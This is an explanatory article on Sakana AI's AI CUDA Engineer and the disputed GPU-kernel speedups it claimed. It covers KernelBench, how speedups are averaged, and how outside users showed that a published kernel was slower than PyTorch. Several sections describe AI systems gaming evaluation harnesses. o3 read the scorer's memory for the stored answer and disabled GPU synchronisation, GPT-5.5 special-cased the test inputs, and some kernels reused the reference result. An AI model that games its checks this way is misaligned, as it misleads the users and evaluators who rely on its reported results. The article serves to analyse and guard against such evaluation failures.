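# Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer: the claimed GPU speedups, the flaw in their checking, and how such claims are judged

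## GPU kernels, speedups and reward hacking

The AI CUDA Engineer is a system of language-model agents that writes code for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which most AI models run. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, announced it on 20 February 2025 and reported that its code ran 10 to 100 times faster than the same operations in PyTorch, a widely used programming library for AI. Within about a day, outside users tried the code and could not reproduce the speedups. Sakana then apologised, said that the system had exploited the company's evaluation code, and promised a revision. The episode is a case of reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a measure without doing what the measure's designers wanted.

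### Kernels, CUDA and PyTorch

An ordinary processor (CPU) is designed to run each sequence of instructions, called a thread, as fast as possible, and it handles a few tens of threads at once. A GPU runs each thread more slowly so that it can run thousands together, according to the *Introduction* to Nvidia's programming guide. This suits neural networks, which mostly repeat the same arithmetic over large arrays of numbers. In 2006 Nvidia introduced CUDA, a platform that lets programmers use its GPUs for any kind of computation, not just graphics.

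A kernel is a small program that runs one operation in parallel on a GPU. The CPU launches it and sets the number of threads. The example in Nvidia's *Intro to CUDA C++* adds two lists of 1,024 numbers using four blocks of 256 threads. Every thread runs the same few lines of code and uses its own index to find the one pair of numbers it must add. After the launch, the CPU continues with its own work unless the programmer makes it wait for the result, so a timer that stops too early measures little more than the launch.

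Most operations are much harder to write well than addition. A GPU has a little fast memory and a lot of slow memory, and moving data between them often takes longer than the arithmetic. One remedy, called fusion, is to load the numbers once and perform several operations on them before writing anything back. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) cites FlashAttention, a kernel for the central operation of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. FlashAttention appeared in 2022, five years after the Transformer. After Nvidia released its Hopper generation of GPUs, specialists needed two more years to adapt the algorithm to them.

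Optimising kernels is worth the work because data centres run the same operations over and over. *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering*, a post by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, puts the savings at hundreds of millions of dollars a year at least. In a footnote, METR estimates that optimised kernels often cut data-centre costs by 30% and could therefore save tens of billions. The gap between these figures shows that they are guesses, but even the lower one is large. Electricity use also falls, since a chip that finishes sooner can go on to other work. Human specialists often charge thousands of dollars per kernel, an expense only heavy users can recover. METR calculated that having OpenAI's o3-mini model optimise a PyTorch program paid for itself, on average, after 27 hours of running the program on one H100, a data-centre GPU.

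Few PyTorch users write kernels themselves. PyTorch multiplies matrices by calling cuBLAS, Nvidia's linear algebra library, and uses another Nvidia library, cuDNN, for common neural-network operations. Nvidia optimises both libraries for each GPU architecture, and established network designs have benefited from years of such tuning, according to the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench* post. A new kernel for plain matrix multiplication therefore competes with some of the best code for that chip, and a tenfold speedup would be astonishing.

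PyTorch code usually runs in one of two ways, and both serve as baselines for timing new kernels. PyTorch eager, the default, executes operations one at a time as the program reaches them. The alternative, torch.compile, first analyses the whole computation, then fuses and rearranges operations where its rules allow. Ouyang and colleagues found that torch.compile was generally faster on sequences of operations and whole networks, but could be slower than eager on small single operations because it adds a fixed overhead to every run.

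### Speedup and its averages

Speedup is the baseline's time divided by the new kernel's time. If PyTorch takes 3 ms and the new kernel takes 1.5 ms, the speedup is 2x. If the new kernel takes 6 ms, twice as long as PyTorch, the speedup is 0.5x.

A single speedup is easy to read. An average over many kernels is less so, as five invented results show:

| Kernel | PyTorch | New kernel | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
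| A | 3 ms | 6 ms | 0.5x |
| B | 3 ms | 3.75 ms | 0.8x |
| C | 3 ms | 3 ms | 1x |
| D | 3 ms | 1.5 ms | 2x |
| E | 3 ms | 0.03 ms | 100x |

The arithmetic mean of the five speedups is 20.9x. The median, the middle value, is 1x. The geometric mean, the fifth root of their product, is 2.4x. A program that called each operation once would take 14.28 ms instead of 15 ms, an overall speedup of 1.05x. Kernel E accounts for nearly all of the arithmetic mean, but it can save at most the 3 ms its operation originally took.

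Many researchers prefer the geometric mean for ratios because a doubling and a halving cancel out. Kernels A and D have an arithmetic mean speedup of 1.25x but a geometric mean of 1x. Even the geometric mean overstates the result if both operations matter equally to a user, since the pair now takes 7.5 ms, up from 6 ms.

Published results show the same spread. *CudaForge* (2025), on a system of agents that write kernels, reports a mean speedup of 1.677x and a median of 1.107x on the KernelBench benchmark. The 75th percentile is 1.592x, so at least three quarters of the results are below the mean. *CUDA-L1* (2025), on a model trained to write kernels, reports a mean of 3.12x and a maximum of 120x on the same benchmark. With 250 tasks, a single 120x result adds almost 0.5x to the mean.

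Other scoring conventions also change the reported speedup. METR's "average speedup" is a geometric mean over the best of many attempts at each task. If every attempt was slower than the original code, METR counted the original instead, so no task could score below 1x. This is a reasonable way to measure what a user would gain, since a user can always keep the old code, but it is a less informative measure of how good the typical generated kernel is.

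### KernelBench

Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, built KernelBench to measure how well language models write kernels. Its 250 tasks are divided into three levels. Level 1 has 100 single operations, such as a matrix multiplication or a convolution. Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations where fusion can help, such as a convolution followed by two simpler steps. Level 3 has 50 whole networks, including AlexNet, an image classifier, and MiniGPT, a small language model.

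Each task supplies a reference program in ordinary PyTorch, together with code that generates random inputs of a fixed size. The language model has to return a replacement program that does the same job. It may choose which operations to rewrite and use whatever technique it likes. An evaluation harness, the code that compiles and judges each candidate, then takes over:

1. It compiles the candidate. Code that does not compile fails.
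2. It runs the reference and the candidate on five sets of random inputs and compares the outputs. In the original release the two could differ by an absolute and relative tolerance of 0.01. Some tolerance is unavoidable, since computers round decimal numbers and a different order of additions gives a slightly different sum. The Stanford lab called its threshold generous and chose it to leave room for lower precision and alternative algorithms.
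3. It runs each program three times to warm up the GPU, then times 100 runs and takes the mean. The speedup is the ratio of the two means.

The benchmark's headline metric, fast<sub>p</sub>, is the share of all tasks for which a model produced a correct kernel more than *p* times as fast as the baseline. Thus fast<sub>1</sub> counts correct kernels that beat PyTorch by any margin. Because the metric doesn't average speedups, an enormous one counts no more than a modest one.

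Ouyang and colleagues tested kernels on five random inputs, since no general procedure can prove that two arbitrary programs always agree. To check whether five were enough, they looked at 100 generated kernels. Fifty passed all five tests and also all 100 tests in a longer run. Nineteen gave wrong values and failed every test in both runs. No kernel was right on some inputs and wrong on others. This is good evidence that five inputs catch accidental mistakes. It is weaker evidence about code produced by a long search for high scores, because such a search can settle on code that fails only in cases the five inputs don't cover.

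In early 2025, DeepSeek-R1 had the best single-attempt result, beating PyTorch eager on 36% of Level 2 tasks. Most models beat it on under 10% of tasks at every level. Ten rounds of feedback from the harness raised DeepSeek-R1's Level 2 score to 72%. The median correct kernel was slower than PyTorch on Levels 1 and 3.

A few large speedups were real. One task multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere except along its diagonal. The reference program builds the full diagonal matrix and performs an ordinary multiplication. Several models wrote kernels that instead scale each row by one number, which gives the same answer, and one of these ran 13 times as fast as PyTorch eager. The speedup came from avoiding the reference program's wasted work, which a competent programmer could also have done by changing a line of PyTorch.

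KernelBench still became the usual benchmark. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) call it the de facto standard in Sakana's later paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, though METR had by then discarded 45 of the 250 tasks as faulty. Models have improved a great deal since, but their measured speedup over PyTorch still depends on the scoring. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested seven recent models in *KernelBench-Verified*. The best, GPT-5.5, reached a geometric mean speedup of 1.43x under the standard rules, but only 0.88x with a faster, more realistic PyTorch baseline and additional hidden tests.

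### Reward hacking

A well-known case of reward hacking comes from the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. A program learned by trial and error to score as many points as possible, because its designers used points as a stand-in for racing well. The program circled to pick up power-ups instead of finishing the course because circling earned more points. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists this among the early examples in which simple learning programs found such behaviour "more or less by accident" and kept it because it scored well.

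The definition does not require intent. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that the boat program had no idea what a race was, so it could not have known that it was missing the point. Recent language models are different. After OpenAI's o3 produced one such exploit, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time. A high score therefore cannot show whether a system "knew" it was missing the point.

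In its strict sense, "reward hacking" refers to training, where the reward is the signal that adjusts a model. METR and many others also use the term more loosely, for when a model games a test that gives it no reward. The loose sense is more useful for systems like Sakana's, which used scores to select pieces of code.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, warns against lumping together the different mechanisms that go by this name. Two of them matter most for kernels. In the first, the code exploits the particular test cases. Zhang and colleagues found an example in a task on ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The test inputs were all between 0 and 1. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that recognised the size of the test input and returned the input unchanged, which was correct for those inputs and gave a speedup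 of 374x.

In the second, the code interferes with the evaluation. When METR asked o3 for a fast kernel, o3 wrote a program that searched the running scorer's memory for the answer the scorer had already computed, and returned that answer. The program also disabled the step that makes the CPU wait for the GPU, so the timer recorded almost no time.

Kernel writing is prone to reward hacking for the same reasons that it attracts researchers. A harness can score a candidate without anyone reading it, so a system can try hundreds per task; METR's agent made 300 attempts at each problem with most models. The score also has no natural limit, unlike an ordinary programming test that ends when every case passes. Running time can always shrink further, and the fastest program is one that skips the work. Only the correctness check prevents this, and the candidate typically runs on the same machine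 as that check, sometimes with access to the right answer. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists several exploits, including kernels that compute nothing and pass because the harness reads memory that still holds the reference result.

It is not always clear whether a kernel is a hack or a clever optimisation. KernelBench allows kernels by design to rely on the fixed input size, since real programs often reuse one size and specialised code is faster. Zhang and colleagues accept this specialisation but reject code that relies on the test's particular values. By that rule the diagonal-matrix kernel is legitimate and the ReLU kernel is a cheat, yet the standard harness passed both and scored the ReLU kernel almost thirty times as high.

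## What Sakana AI built and what it claimed in February 2025

Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer was a program that sent prompts to existing language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, tested the code that came back, and used the results to build the next prompts. In *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) divided the process into four stages and applied it to all 250 KernelBench tasks, timing the kernels on an H100. All six authors worked at Sakana, including its chief executive, David Ha.

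Sakana edited this paper after the launch. It also replaced the launch post with the abstract of the later paper by Lange and colleagues, which presents a redesigned system. The original claims still appear in the edited paper, on its web page and in reports from the days around the launch, but the figures in these sources do not always agree.

### From PyTorch to a working kernel

PyTorch programmers usually define an operation or a network as an object, called a module, that stores its own weights. In the first stage, a language model rewrites the module as a plain function that takes the weights as inputs. The system then runs both versions on random data to check that they agree. The standard KernelBench procedure goes straight from module to kernel, which Lange and colleagues found difficult for the models. They suspected that the extra step helps because a model no longer has to work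 out which weights the object contains. Every model they tested could convert single operations and short sequences, but only OpenAI's o1, at its high reasoning setting, converted all 50 whole networks. Claude Sonnet 3.5 converted 42.

In the second stage, a model translates the function into CUDA. The system compiles the result, runs it and compares its output with PyTorch's. When an attempt fails, a separate language model call summarizes the error message, and the system adds the summary to the prompt for the next attempt. Each model had ten attempts. On Level 1, o1-preview, an early version of o1, translated 63 of the 100 tasks when its attempts were independent and 89 when it could use the errors from earlier attempts.

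Lange and colleagues report a success rate of about 91.6% over all 250 tasks for o1-preview with feedback, compared with about 62.4% on the KernelBench leaderboard at the time. However, their tables list 89, 97 and 32 translated tasks for o1-preview on the three levels, which is 87.2% of the total. The 91.6% figure matches the 229 tasks that at least one of the models translated.

The working kernels were not always fast. The median Level 1 kernel from o1-preview ran at 0.43x the baseline speed. With the fastest translation of each task from any model, the median was 0.97x on Level 1, 1.05x on Level 2 and 1.01x on Level 3. Rough parity is a respectable result, since the prompts at this stage did not ask for speed.

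Some translations also relied heavily on PyTorch. Lange and colleagues print one for ResNet18, an image classifier from Level 3. It is C++ code that calls PyTorch's functions for convolution, normalisation and ReLU in the same order as the original program. The listing contains no new GPU kernel, and the translation ran at 1.04x.

### Evolution, crossover and the archive

The third stage searches for faster code. Starting from the working kernel, the system runs ten rounds of four new candidates each, or 40 per task. o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and GPT-4o write the candidates. After each round, the system checks their outputs, times them and collects profiling data, which show where a program spends its time and memory. The next prompt contains up to five correct kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest, with some of the profiling data and general advice such as changing the size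 of the thread blocks. The system alternates between asking for a whole new kernel and asking for small edits.

This resembles biological evolution in that candidates vary and the fastest correct ones shape the next generation. The language models' weights stay fixed, so only the stock of code improves, and the harness alone determines what counts as an improvement.

The system also prompts a model to combine techniques from different kernels, a step called crossover. To choose the kernels, it turns the text of each one into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that places similar programs close together. It then groups the kernels into three clusters and takes the fastest from each. Lange and colleagues report that the models "frequently gravitated toward similar optimization strategies", and drawing on separate clusters helps with this problem.

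The search on ResNet18 worked as its designers intended. One early candidate merged an addition and the ReLU after it into a single kernel, which raised the speedup from 1.04x to 1.32x. Later candidates arranged the threads in 16-by-16 blocks to match the two-dimensional images and kept intermediate values in the GPU's fast memory. The best reached 1.44x. These are standard techniques, and the gain is believable.

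In the fourth stage, the system finds earlier tasks whose PyTorch code is most similar to the new task's and adds their kernels to the prompt as examples. With such examples, it translated six of the fifteen tasks that the second stage had failed to translate. Three of the six kernels matched PyTorch's speed, and the other three ran at 0.01x to 0.03x of it, although Lange and colleagues note that these could still serve as starting points for optimisation. In a separate test on six tasks, plain translated kernels usually made better examples than optimised ones. Lange and colleagues suggest that patterns are clearer to a model in simpler code.

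The evidence for the individual components is thin. Lange and colleagues varied them one at a time on the same six tasks and wrote that the search without crossover was consistently the worst. But their chart shows it was the best on one task, a sequence built around a 3D convolution, with 1.41x against 1.39x and 1.36x. Most of the differences were small, except on multiplication of lower triangular matrices, which have only zeros above the diagonal. The best kernel for that task reached 0.49x without crossover, 4.41x with crossover every second round and 0.65x with crossover every fourth round. A lucky candidate, or one that exploited a flaw in the check, more likely explains the jump than crossover does, because using crossover half as often should not have removed nearly all of the benefit.

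The whole process cost an estimated $15 in model fees per kernel and took under two hours, so even modest speedups would have been worthwhile.

### The claims and their scope

The best-known claim, from the launch post, was of "speedups as high as 10—100x faster than native and compiled kernels", as quoted by Clark in *Import AI 401*, an issue of his AI newsletter. "Native" is Sakana's term for PyTorch eager, and "compiled" refers to torch.compile. The words "as high as" make this a maximum, though it is hard to know what a maximum of 10 to 100 means. Halfacree (2025), in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, left out that qualification and reported that the kernels ran between 10 and 100 times faster on common PyTorch operations.

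The main claims had very different scopes:

| Claimed speedup | What it covered |
|---|---|
| 10–100x | Common machine-learning operations, compared with PyTorch |
| Up to 5x | Work that already used existing CUDA kernels |
| 1.52x (median) | The 186 of 250 KernelBench tasks on which the new kernel at least matched PyTorch eager |
| About 57x | One operation, multiplication by a diagonal matrix |
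| 7.02x | VanillaRNNHidden, a small recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step |
| 1.4x | LeNet5, an early image classifier |
| 1.24x | EfficientNetB2, a more recent image classifier |

The fivefold claim is the hardest to trace. In their main results, Lange and colleagues compare their kernels with PyTorch eager, torch.compile and model-written kernels from the KernelBench leaderboard. They do not compare them with kernels that companies already had in production.

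The diagonal-matrix speedup is weak evidence of skill in GPU programming, because it comes from the KernelBench task with the wasteful reference program. Earlier models had already reached 13x on that task.

Some of the reported speedups for whole networks are inconsistent. The table in the edited paper gives 7.02x for the recurrent network, but a bar chart in the same paper shows 2.91x for that network's best kernel. For EfficientNetB2, the table gives 2.37x over eager PyTorch and 1.63x over torch.compile, both well above the 1.24x that Halfacree reported from the launch. Sakana may have changed the EfficientNetB2 number when it edited the paper, or the launch and table figures may come from different kernels or timing runs.

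### The headline and the median

Lange and colleagues reported medians and criticised METR for relying on average speedups, which they thought made its results hard to assess. Their medians show how unusual a tenfold speedup was:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median over eager, all tasks | 1.13x | 1.54x | 1.29x | 1.34x |
| Median over eager, successful tasks only | 1.52x | 1.63x | 1.42x | 1.52x |
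| Median over torch.compile, all tasks | 2.53x | 1.45x | 0.92x | 1.49x |
| Tasks at 1x or better against eager | 63 | 93 | 30 | 186 |
| Tasks at 1x or better against torch.compile | 69 | 61 | 19 | 149 |

The abstract gives a median speedup of 1.52x, which excludes the 64 tasks on which the system failed to match PyTorch. The median across all tasks was 1.34x. METR's convention of counting each failure as 1x would at least have kept the 64 tasks in the calculation. The label "successful" was also generous, because it included kernels that were exactly as fast as PyTorch.

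The median speedup of 1.34x cuts running time by about a quarter. The advertised speedups of 10x to 100x, all more than seven times the median, would cut it by 90% to 99%.

Very few tasks reached that range. In the edited paper, the charts of highlighted results cover 70 tasks, and only four exceed 10x. One is the diagonal-matrix task. The other three are Level 2 sequences, two built around 3D convolutions and one around a matrix multiplication. The charts show a selection, so other tasks could have passed 10x, but the authors would have had little reason to leave such results out.

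The two 3D-convolution kernels were already 112 and 59 times as fast as PyTorch at the end of the second stage, before the system had started to optimise for speed. A hundredfold gain from a prompt that did not ask for a fast kernel should have led to a closer look at both the task and the kernel.

On the paper's web page, Lange and colleagues still advertise larger speedups, of up to 381x for instance normalisation, a standard rescaling step in image networks, and 147x for lower triangular matrix multiplication. The abstract of the edited paper mentions neither. The paper's charts put instance normalisation at about 4x, and its best result for the triangular multiplication is about 4.5x. The web page also gives the 1.34x median.

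### From faster kernels to faster training

News reports soon turned these results into claims about AI training. Nikkei's story of 20 February was headlined *Japan's Sakana AI touts breakthrough in more efficient AI training* (Ground News, 2025). ARPU, a business newsletter that relayed Nikkei's reporting, went further with the headline *Sakana AI Claims 100x Boost in AI Training Efficiency*. Another newsletter, The Current, reported that the system aimed to cut the cost and time of training models.

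Sakana had encouraged this reading. Clark quotes the company as saying that its technology could "accelerate both the training and running (inference) of foundation models", and ARPU quotes it calling the project "an important step toward making AI a million times faster". The Japanese news site ITmedia put the millionfold goal in its headline, according to links collected in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*. Sakana was stating its ambitions and had not measured any such gain.

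Training a network involves a forward pass, which produces an output, and a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change. Lange and colleagues optimised only the forward pass, so their experiments did not test training. They listed this among their limitations and noted that generating matching code for both passes is considerably more complicated, partly because the program has to store intermediate values from the forward pass for use in the backward pass.

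Level 3, which consists of whole networks, is the fairest guide to forward-pass performance. Its median speedup was 1.29x over PyTorch eager and 0.92x over torch.compile. For an engineer already using torch.compile, switching to Sakana's kernel would therefore typically have increased running time by about 9%.

### What Sakana disclosed about cheating

Sakana knew before the launch that its system could cheat. Before outside users' findings led him to update his article, Halfacree had reported that the company threw out some early results because the system had found a way to reuse the output of an earlier PyTorch run instead of computing its own.

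METR had described much the same problem in a post six days before the launch. When its researchers inspected their kernels by hand, they removed one result that was "way too fast". METR believed the kernel had allocated new memory and received the block where the reference program had just stored the right answer. Lange and colleagues cite the post, but for METR's filtering of faulty KernelBench tasks.

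Lange and colleagues did not apply that filtering. They used the tasks unchanged so that others could compare results directly with KernelBench. As a safeguard, they tested the accuracy of their best kernels "over a range of inputs" and checked them qualitatively for "exploitative/trivial CUDA code". They added that any kernels "slated for deployment must be rigorously checked".

The paper's most general warning about cheating appears under ethical considerations, where the authors report that they "occasionally discovered that LLMs could exploit non-robust correctness tests" and recommend thorough testing and human review before anyone deploys such code. This was a fair warning to users, but it left out how many results the authors had discarded and whether they had closed the loophole and rerun the search.

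Those omissions matter because a search that has found one way around a check is likely to find it again. Deleting the offending kernels does not change which code the harness rewards. A manual review of the top kernels is useful, but the reviewer has to recognise the exploit, and the review does not cover the thousands of other kernels in the results.

In the edited paper, Sakana makes a stronger admission, describing a memory exploit that "in a small percentage of cases, allowed [the system] to avoid checking for correctness". Sakana thanks a Twitter user in the same passage for testing the kernels, so it must have written the passage after the launch.

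### The paper, the leaderboard and the kernel archive

Along with the paper, Sakana published a website with a leaderboard of kernels, and released the kernel archive as a dataset on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The website has a page for each kernel. The page for *18_Matmul_with_transposed_both*, for example, shows the PyTorch code for multiplying two transposed matrices under the name of the kernel meant to replace it. The archive also includes profiling data, error messages and the speedups over both PyTorch baselines. Anyone can reuse it with attribution under its CC BY 4.0 licence, and Sakana hoped that other developers would train models on it.

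Launch reports mention either about 30,000 kernels or more than 17,000, and both numbers come from the same archive. According to Lange and colleagues, it contains 30,615 kernels, of which 17,481 passed the correctness check. The rest failed to compile, crashed or gave wrong answers. About half of the kernels that passed, 8,690, were faster than PyTorch eager.

The count of 17,481 is probably wrong. For Level 3, the paper lists 3,271 correct kernels and 2,249 incorrect ones. But it also lists 2,660 that failed to compile or run and 611 that gave wrong answers, which add up to 3,271. The correct and incorrect totals therefore appear to be swapped. If so, 16,459 kernels passed the check.

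Sakana called the archive "verified", meaning only that its own harness had accepted the kernels. The release included the code, the reference programs and the speedup Sakana had recorded for each kernel, so outsiders could test the claims.

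## How outside users reran the kernels and found the problem

On 20 February 2025, the day of the launch, a pseudonymous X user, main_horse, benchmarked one of the published kernels. Sakana had listed it as 150 times as fast as PyTorch, but main_horse found it about three times slower than PyTorch. Lucas Beyer, a computer vision researcher then at OpenAI, reported the same figure that day and traced the false speedup to a bug in the kernel's code. OpenAI's o3-mini model had found the bug in 11 seconds, according to *AI Engineer Summit Day 1*, an issue of AINews, a newsletter that summarises AI discussions on social media.

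### From the launch to Sakana's admission

X builds the time of posting into each post's identification number, which dates two of the main posts to the minute:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 February | Sakana announces the system and publishes the kernels; main_horse benchmarks the 150x kernel |
| 20 February, 09:45 UTC (18:45 in Tokyo) | Beyer posts his diagnosis |
| 20 February, 16:23 UTC (01:23 the next day in Tokyo) | Tri Dao, the lead author of FlashAttention, comments on the results |
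| 21 February | Japanese researchers and developers argue over the failure; Sakana admits the problem (by then 22 February in Japan) |
| 24 February | Halfacree adds the admission to his article, and Clark covers the cheating in his newsletter |

Beyer's diagnosis therefore appeared before launch day ended in Tokyo. Other objections may have come even sooner. According to a Japanese post collected on Scrapbox, an Nvidia engineer called the paper full of mistakes an hour after its release.

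Dao objected on different grounds, reportedly saying that Sakana's results were about 30 times above the theoretical maximum. Making that comparison requires knowledge of the GPU but doesn't require testing the code.

In its statement, Sakana thanked main_horse by name for testing the kernels. Clark likewise credited the discovery to a single Twitter user who had examined some of them. Beyer explained the result and drew lessons from it.

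In Japan, people disagreed about how bad the mistake was. Shane Gu, an AI researcher, complained that Sakana had only prompted other companies' models and then announced the results with great fanfare, without running even intuitive tests. He doubted that a company unable to do basic checks could develop products, which he thought need a hundred times as much care as research. Another user, Kyo Takano, objected to people who called the paper a joke or a malicious lie. Takano thought that Sakana had treated matching outputs as proof of matching computations, and that an earlier result had escaped detection because a kernel behaved unexpectedly. On this view, the flaw was unintended and could be detected only afterward.

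Takano was probably right about intent, but "after the fact" could still have meant before the launch. Sakana could have run the same benchmark as main_horse before publishing, and it had reason to, because it had already caught the system reusing PyTorch's output.

### The 150x kernel

The kernel probably multiplied lower triangular matrices, which is task 15 in Level 1 of KernelBench. Lange and colleagues' web page lists a speedup of up to 147x for this operation, which rounds to 150x. The only larger speedup on the page, 381x for instance normalisation, is much too high to be the same result.

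The measured speed, 0.33x that of PyTorch, also fits. In the edited paper, Lange and colleagues report 0.36x for their first working kernel on the triangular task, before any optimisation. An ordinary kernel for this task evidently runs at about a third of PyTorch's speed, and the publicised kernel seems to have been no better.

Lange and colleagues also used the triangular task to test variations of their system, and their charts cover twelve different configurations. These were the best speedups:

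| What varied | Best speedup over PyTorch eager |
|---|---|
| One, two or four language models | 0.52x, 0.78x, 2.03x |
| No profiling data, Nvidia's profiler, Nvidia's profiler with a code checker | 1.00x, 0.44x, 1.06x |
| Random, translated or optimised kernels as examples | 0.44x, 1.19x, 0.60x |
| No crossover, or crossover every second round | 0.49x, 4.41x |
| Standard configuration in three of the four comparisons | 0.65x |

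In seven of the twelve searches, even the best candidate was slower than PyTorch. The highest speedup was 4.41x, 3% of the advertised 147x. Sakana edited the paper after the launch, so readers on 20 February may have seen different charts. Still, a 147x speedup would be an extreme outlier on a task where the system usually failed to match PyTorch.

Suppose that PyTorch needs 3 ms for the multiplication. With the claimed 150x speedup, the kernel would finish in 0.02 ms. The kernel actually ran three times slower than PyTorch, so it would take 9 ms, or 450 times as long as claimed. Differences between GPUs or software versions can change a speedup, but they could not plausibly produce a gap that large. Sakana's benchmark must have measured something other than the time the kernel needed to do the multiplication.

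### Beyer's diagnosis and three lessons

A language model helped find the bug, but the benchmark showed that the speedup was false. The slow result could have come from a mistake in main_horse's test, but the bug gave a separate reason to distrust the original number. The measured slowdown also made it less likely that the bug report was wrong or irrelevant to speed.

AINews lists three lessons that Beyer drew from the episode. The first was that straightforward CUDA code is unlikely to beat optimised kernels. Lange and colleagues also found matrix multiplication kernels hard to improve, and suggest that the models had not seen the best existing code in training because it is often proprietary. If that explanation is right, a 147x speedup on a matrix multiplication is especially suspicious.

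The first lesson has exceptions when the baseline does unnecessary work. Multiplying two large lower triangular matrices as if they were full wastes about five-sixths of the arithmetic on zeros. A kernel that skipped the zeros and was otherwise as efficient as Nvidia's library could therefore be about six times as fast. A 4.41x speedup is conceivable for very good code, but skipping the zeros could not explain a speedup anywhere near 147x.

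Nvidia's libraries can also be beaten. *CUDA-L2* (2025), published ten months after the launch, describes a system trained by reinforcement learning whose matrix multiplication kernels outperform cuBLAS. The paper also gives an example of what experts consider a good result, a 13% gain that engineers on Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM team achieved by optimising one type of matrix multiplication for a single model, DeepSeek-R1. Beyer's lesson still holds for simple code and enormous speedups, but it doesn't mean that nobody can beat cuBLAS.

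Beyer's second lesson was that inconsistent benchmark results indicate a problem. Sakana had run its benchmark twice and got wildly different results, which he said should have made the team stop. A matrix multiplication does the same amount of work every time on the same GPU with inputs of the same size. Its running time varies a little with temperature, clock speed and other programs, but a large difference suggests that one run skipped some work or the timer missed it. Averaging the two runs would have hidden that difference.

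Beyer's third lesson was that o3-mini is very good at debugging. He worked for the company that made the model, and one success is little evidence of how often it finds such bugs. A model asked what is wrong with a program can also find fault with correct code, so someone still has to test its answer. But Sakana was already using o3-mini to write candidate kernels and could have asked it quickly and at little cost. Sakana's system did have a model summarise the errors of failed translations, but the 150x kernel had passed the check, so there were no errors to summarise.

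### How to rerun a published kernel

The same kind of test works for any published kernel. It has five steps:

1. Pick the most extreme result. If a harness has a flaw that makes kernels look faster, the worst cases will tend to collect at the top of the ranking. Sakana's archive recorded a speedup for every working kernel, so finding the top results took little effort. There was also something to compare them with: six days earlier, METR had reported an average speedup of 1.81x for o3-mini with its own agent, and 2.01x when it took the best result from any model on each problem. Against those averages, 150x stands out. Before running anything, a tester should also read the code. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab lists programs that call PyTorch's existing operations instead of containing a new kernel among the common forms of reward hacking, and a reader can spot these without a GPU.

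2. Compile the kernel as its authors did. Lange and colleagues loaded their code through PyTorch's tools for C++ extensions, which any PyTorch user can install. The kernel pages contain the CUDA source and the C++ code that connects it to PyTorch. On the page for multiplying two transposed matrices, for instance, Sakana AI published code that reads the matrix sizes from the inputs, reserves memory for the answer and arranges the threads in 16-by-16 blocks. A tester can therefore keep the original settings, which matters because a badly chosen block size can make a good kernel slow. Ideally, the tester would also use an H100, as Sakana did.

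3. Give it fresh inputs and check the answer. The inputs should have the size for which the kernel was written but contain new numbers. It is best to run the kernel before the PyTorch reference, or in a separate process, so that it cannot pick up an answer left in memory. Some inputs have answers that are known in advance: multiplying a matrix by the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, must return the matrix unchanged. Here the supposedly verified kernel contained a bug. If a kernel fails this step, the speedup recorded for it is meaningless, however carefully someone measured it.

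4. Time it independently. The tester should write a new timer, because reusing the authors' timer can reproduce their error. It has to wait for the GPU to finish and leave out the warm-up runs. The tester should then repeat the whole measurement to see whether the results agree. With main_horse's benchmark the supposed 150x speedup became a slowdown.

5. Compare the result with PyTorch and with the claim. PyTorch has to run on the same GPU with the same inputs and the same timer. If the published speedup is 1.5x and the new one is 1.4x, a different GPU or a newer version of PyTorch may be responsible. If the published speedup is 150x and the new one is 0.33x, the original test is the obvious suspect.

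If a kernel fails such a test, the harness is also in doubt, because the same flaw could have let other wrong kernels through. One failure does not show how many, especially when the kernel was picked for having the top result. Such a kernel is unusual, and its failure does not show that a typical kernel with a claimed speedup of 1.3x is wrong too. Estimating how much these errors changed Sakana's median speedup would require testing a random sample of kernels, or rerunning all of them, with a better check.

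A Japanese article by o_ob on the blogging site note, linked from Scrapbox, set out to review Sakana's mistakes thoroughly. It comes with code for Colab, Google's service for running programs in a web browser, so readers could repeat its checks without owning a GPU. One Scrapbox commenter who otherwise criticized the pile-on considered this level of scrutiny fair.

### Why publishing the code mattered

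Sakana deserves credit for a release that let outsiders test the exact program behind a claim. Halfacree's update to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* says that third-party analysis had failed to verify the speedups. This finding is stronger than if the analysts had written their own kernels and failed to make them fast.

Without the code, critics could still have argued that the results were implausible. Dao compared them with the theoretical maximum using only the reported performance and the GPU's specifications. Beyer's first lesson would have applied too, and careful readers could have noticed how far the advertised speedups were from the medians. These are good reasons for doubt, but Sakana could have replied that its system had found an unusual algorithm.

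Outsiders would have had to rebuild the system and repeat the search to test that reply. Sakana estimated the model fees at $15 per kernel, so the fees for one task were affordable, but building and checking such a system would have cost much more in engineers' time. METR spent about four engineer-weeks on its own kernel project. Even a faithful copy might not have produced the same kernel, because language models give different answers to the same prompt. If a copy had reached only a 2x speedup, Sakana could have blamed bad luck, different prompts or a weaker model.

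Outside users could not have located the bug without the kernel's code. main_horse needed a program to run, and o3-mini found the bug by examining the source. A short video of the system at work or a table of speedups would have given them nothing to test.

Outsiders needed only one of the kernels Sakana released to disprove the 150x claim. Finding out how many others in the archive had passed for the same reason was a much larger job, and it fell mainly to Sakana, which had the harness and the search records.

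## How wrong kernels passed the correctness check

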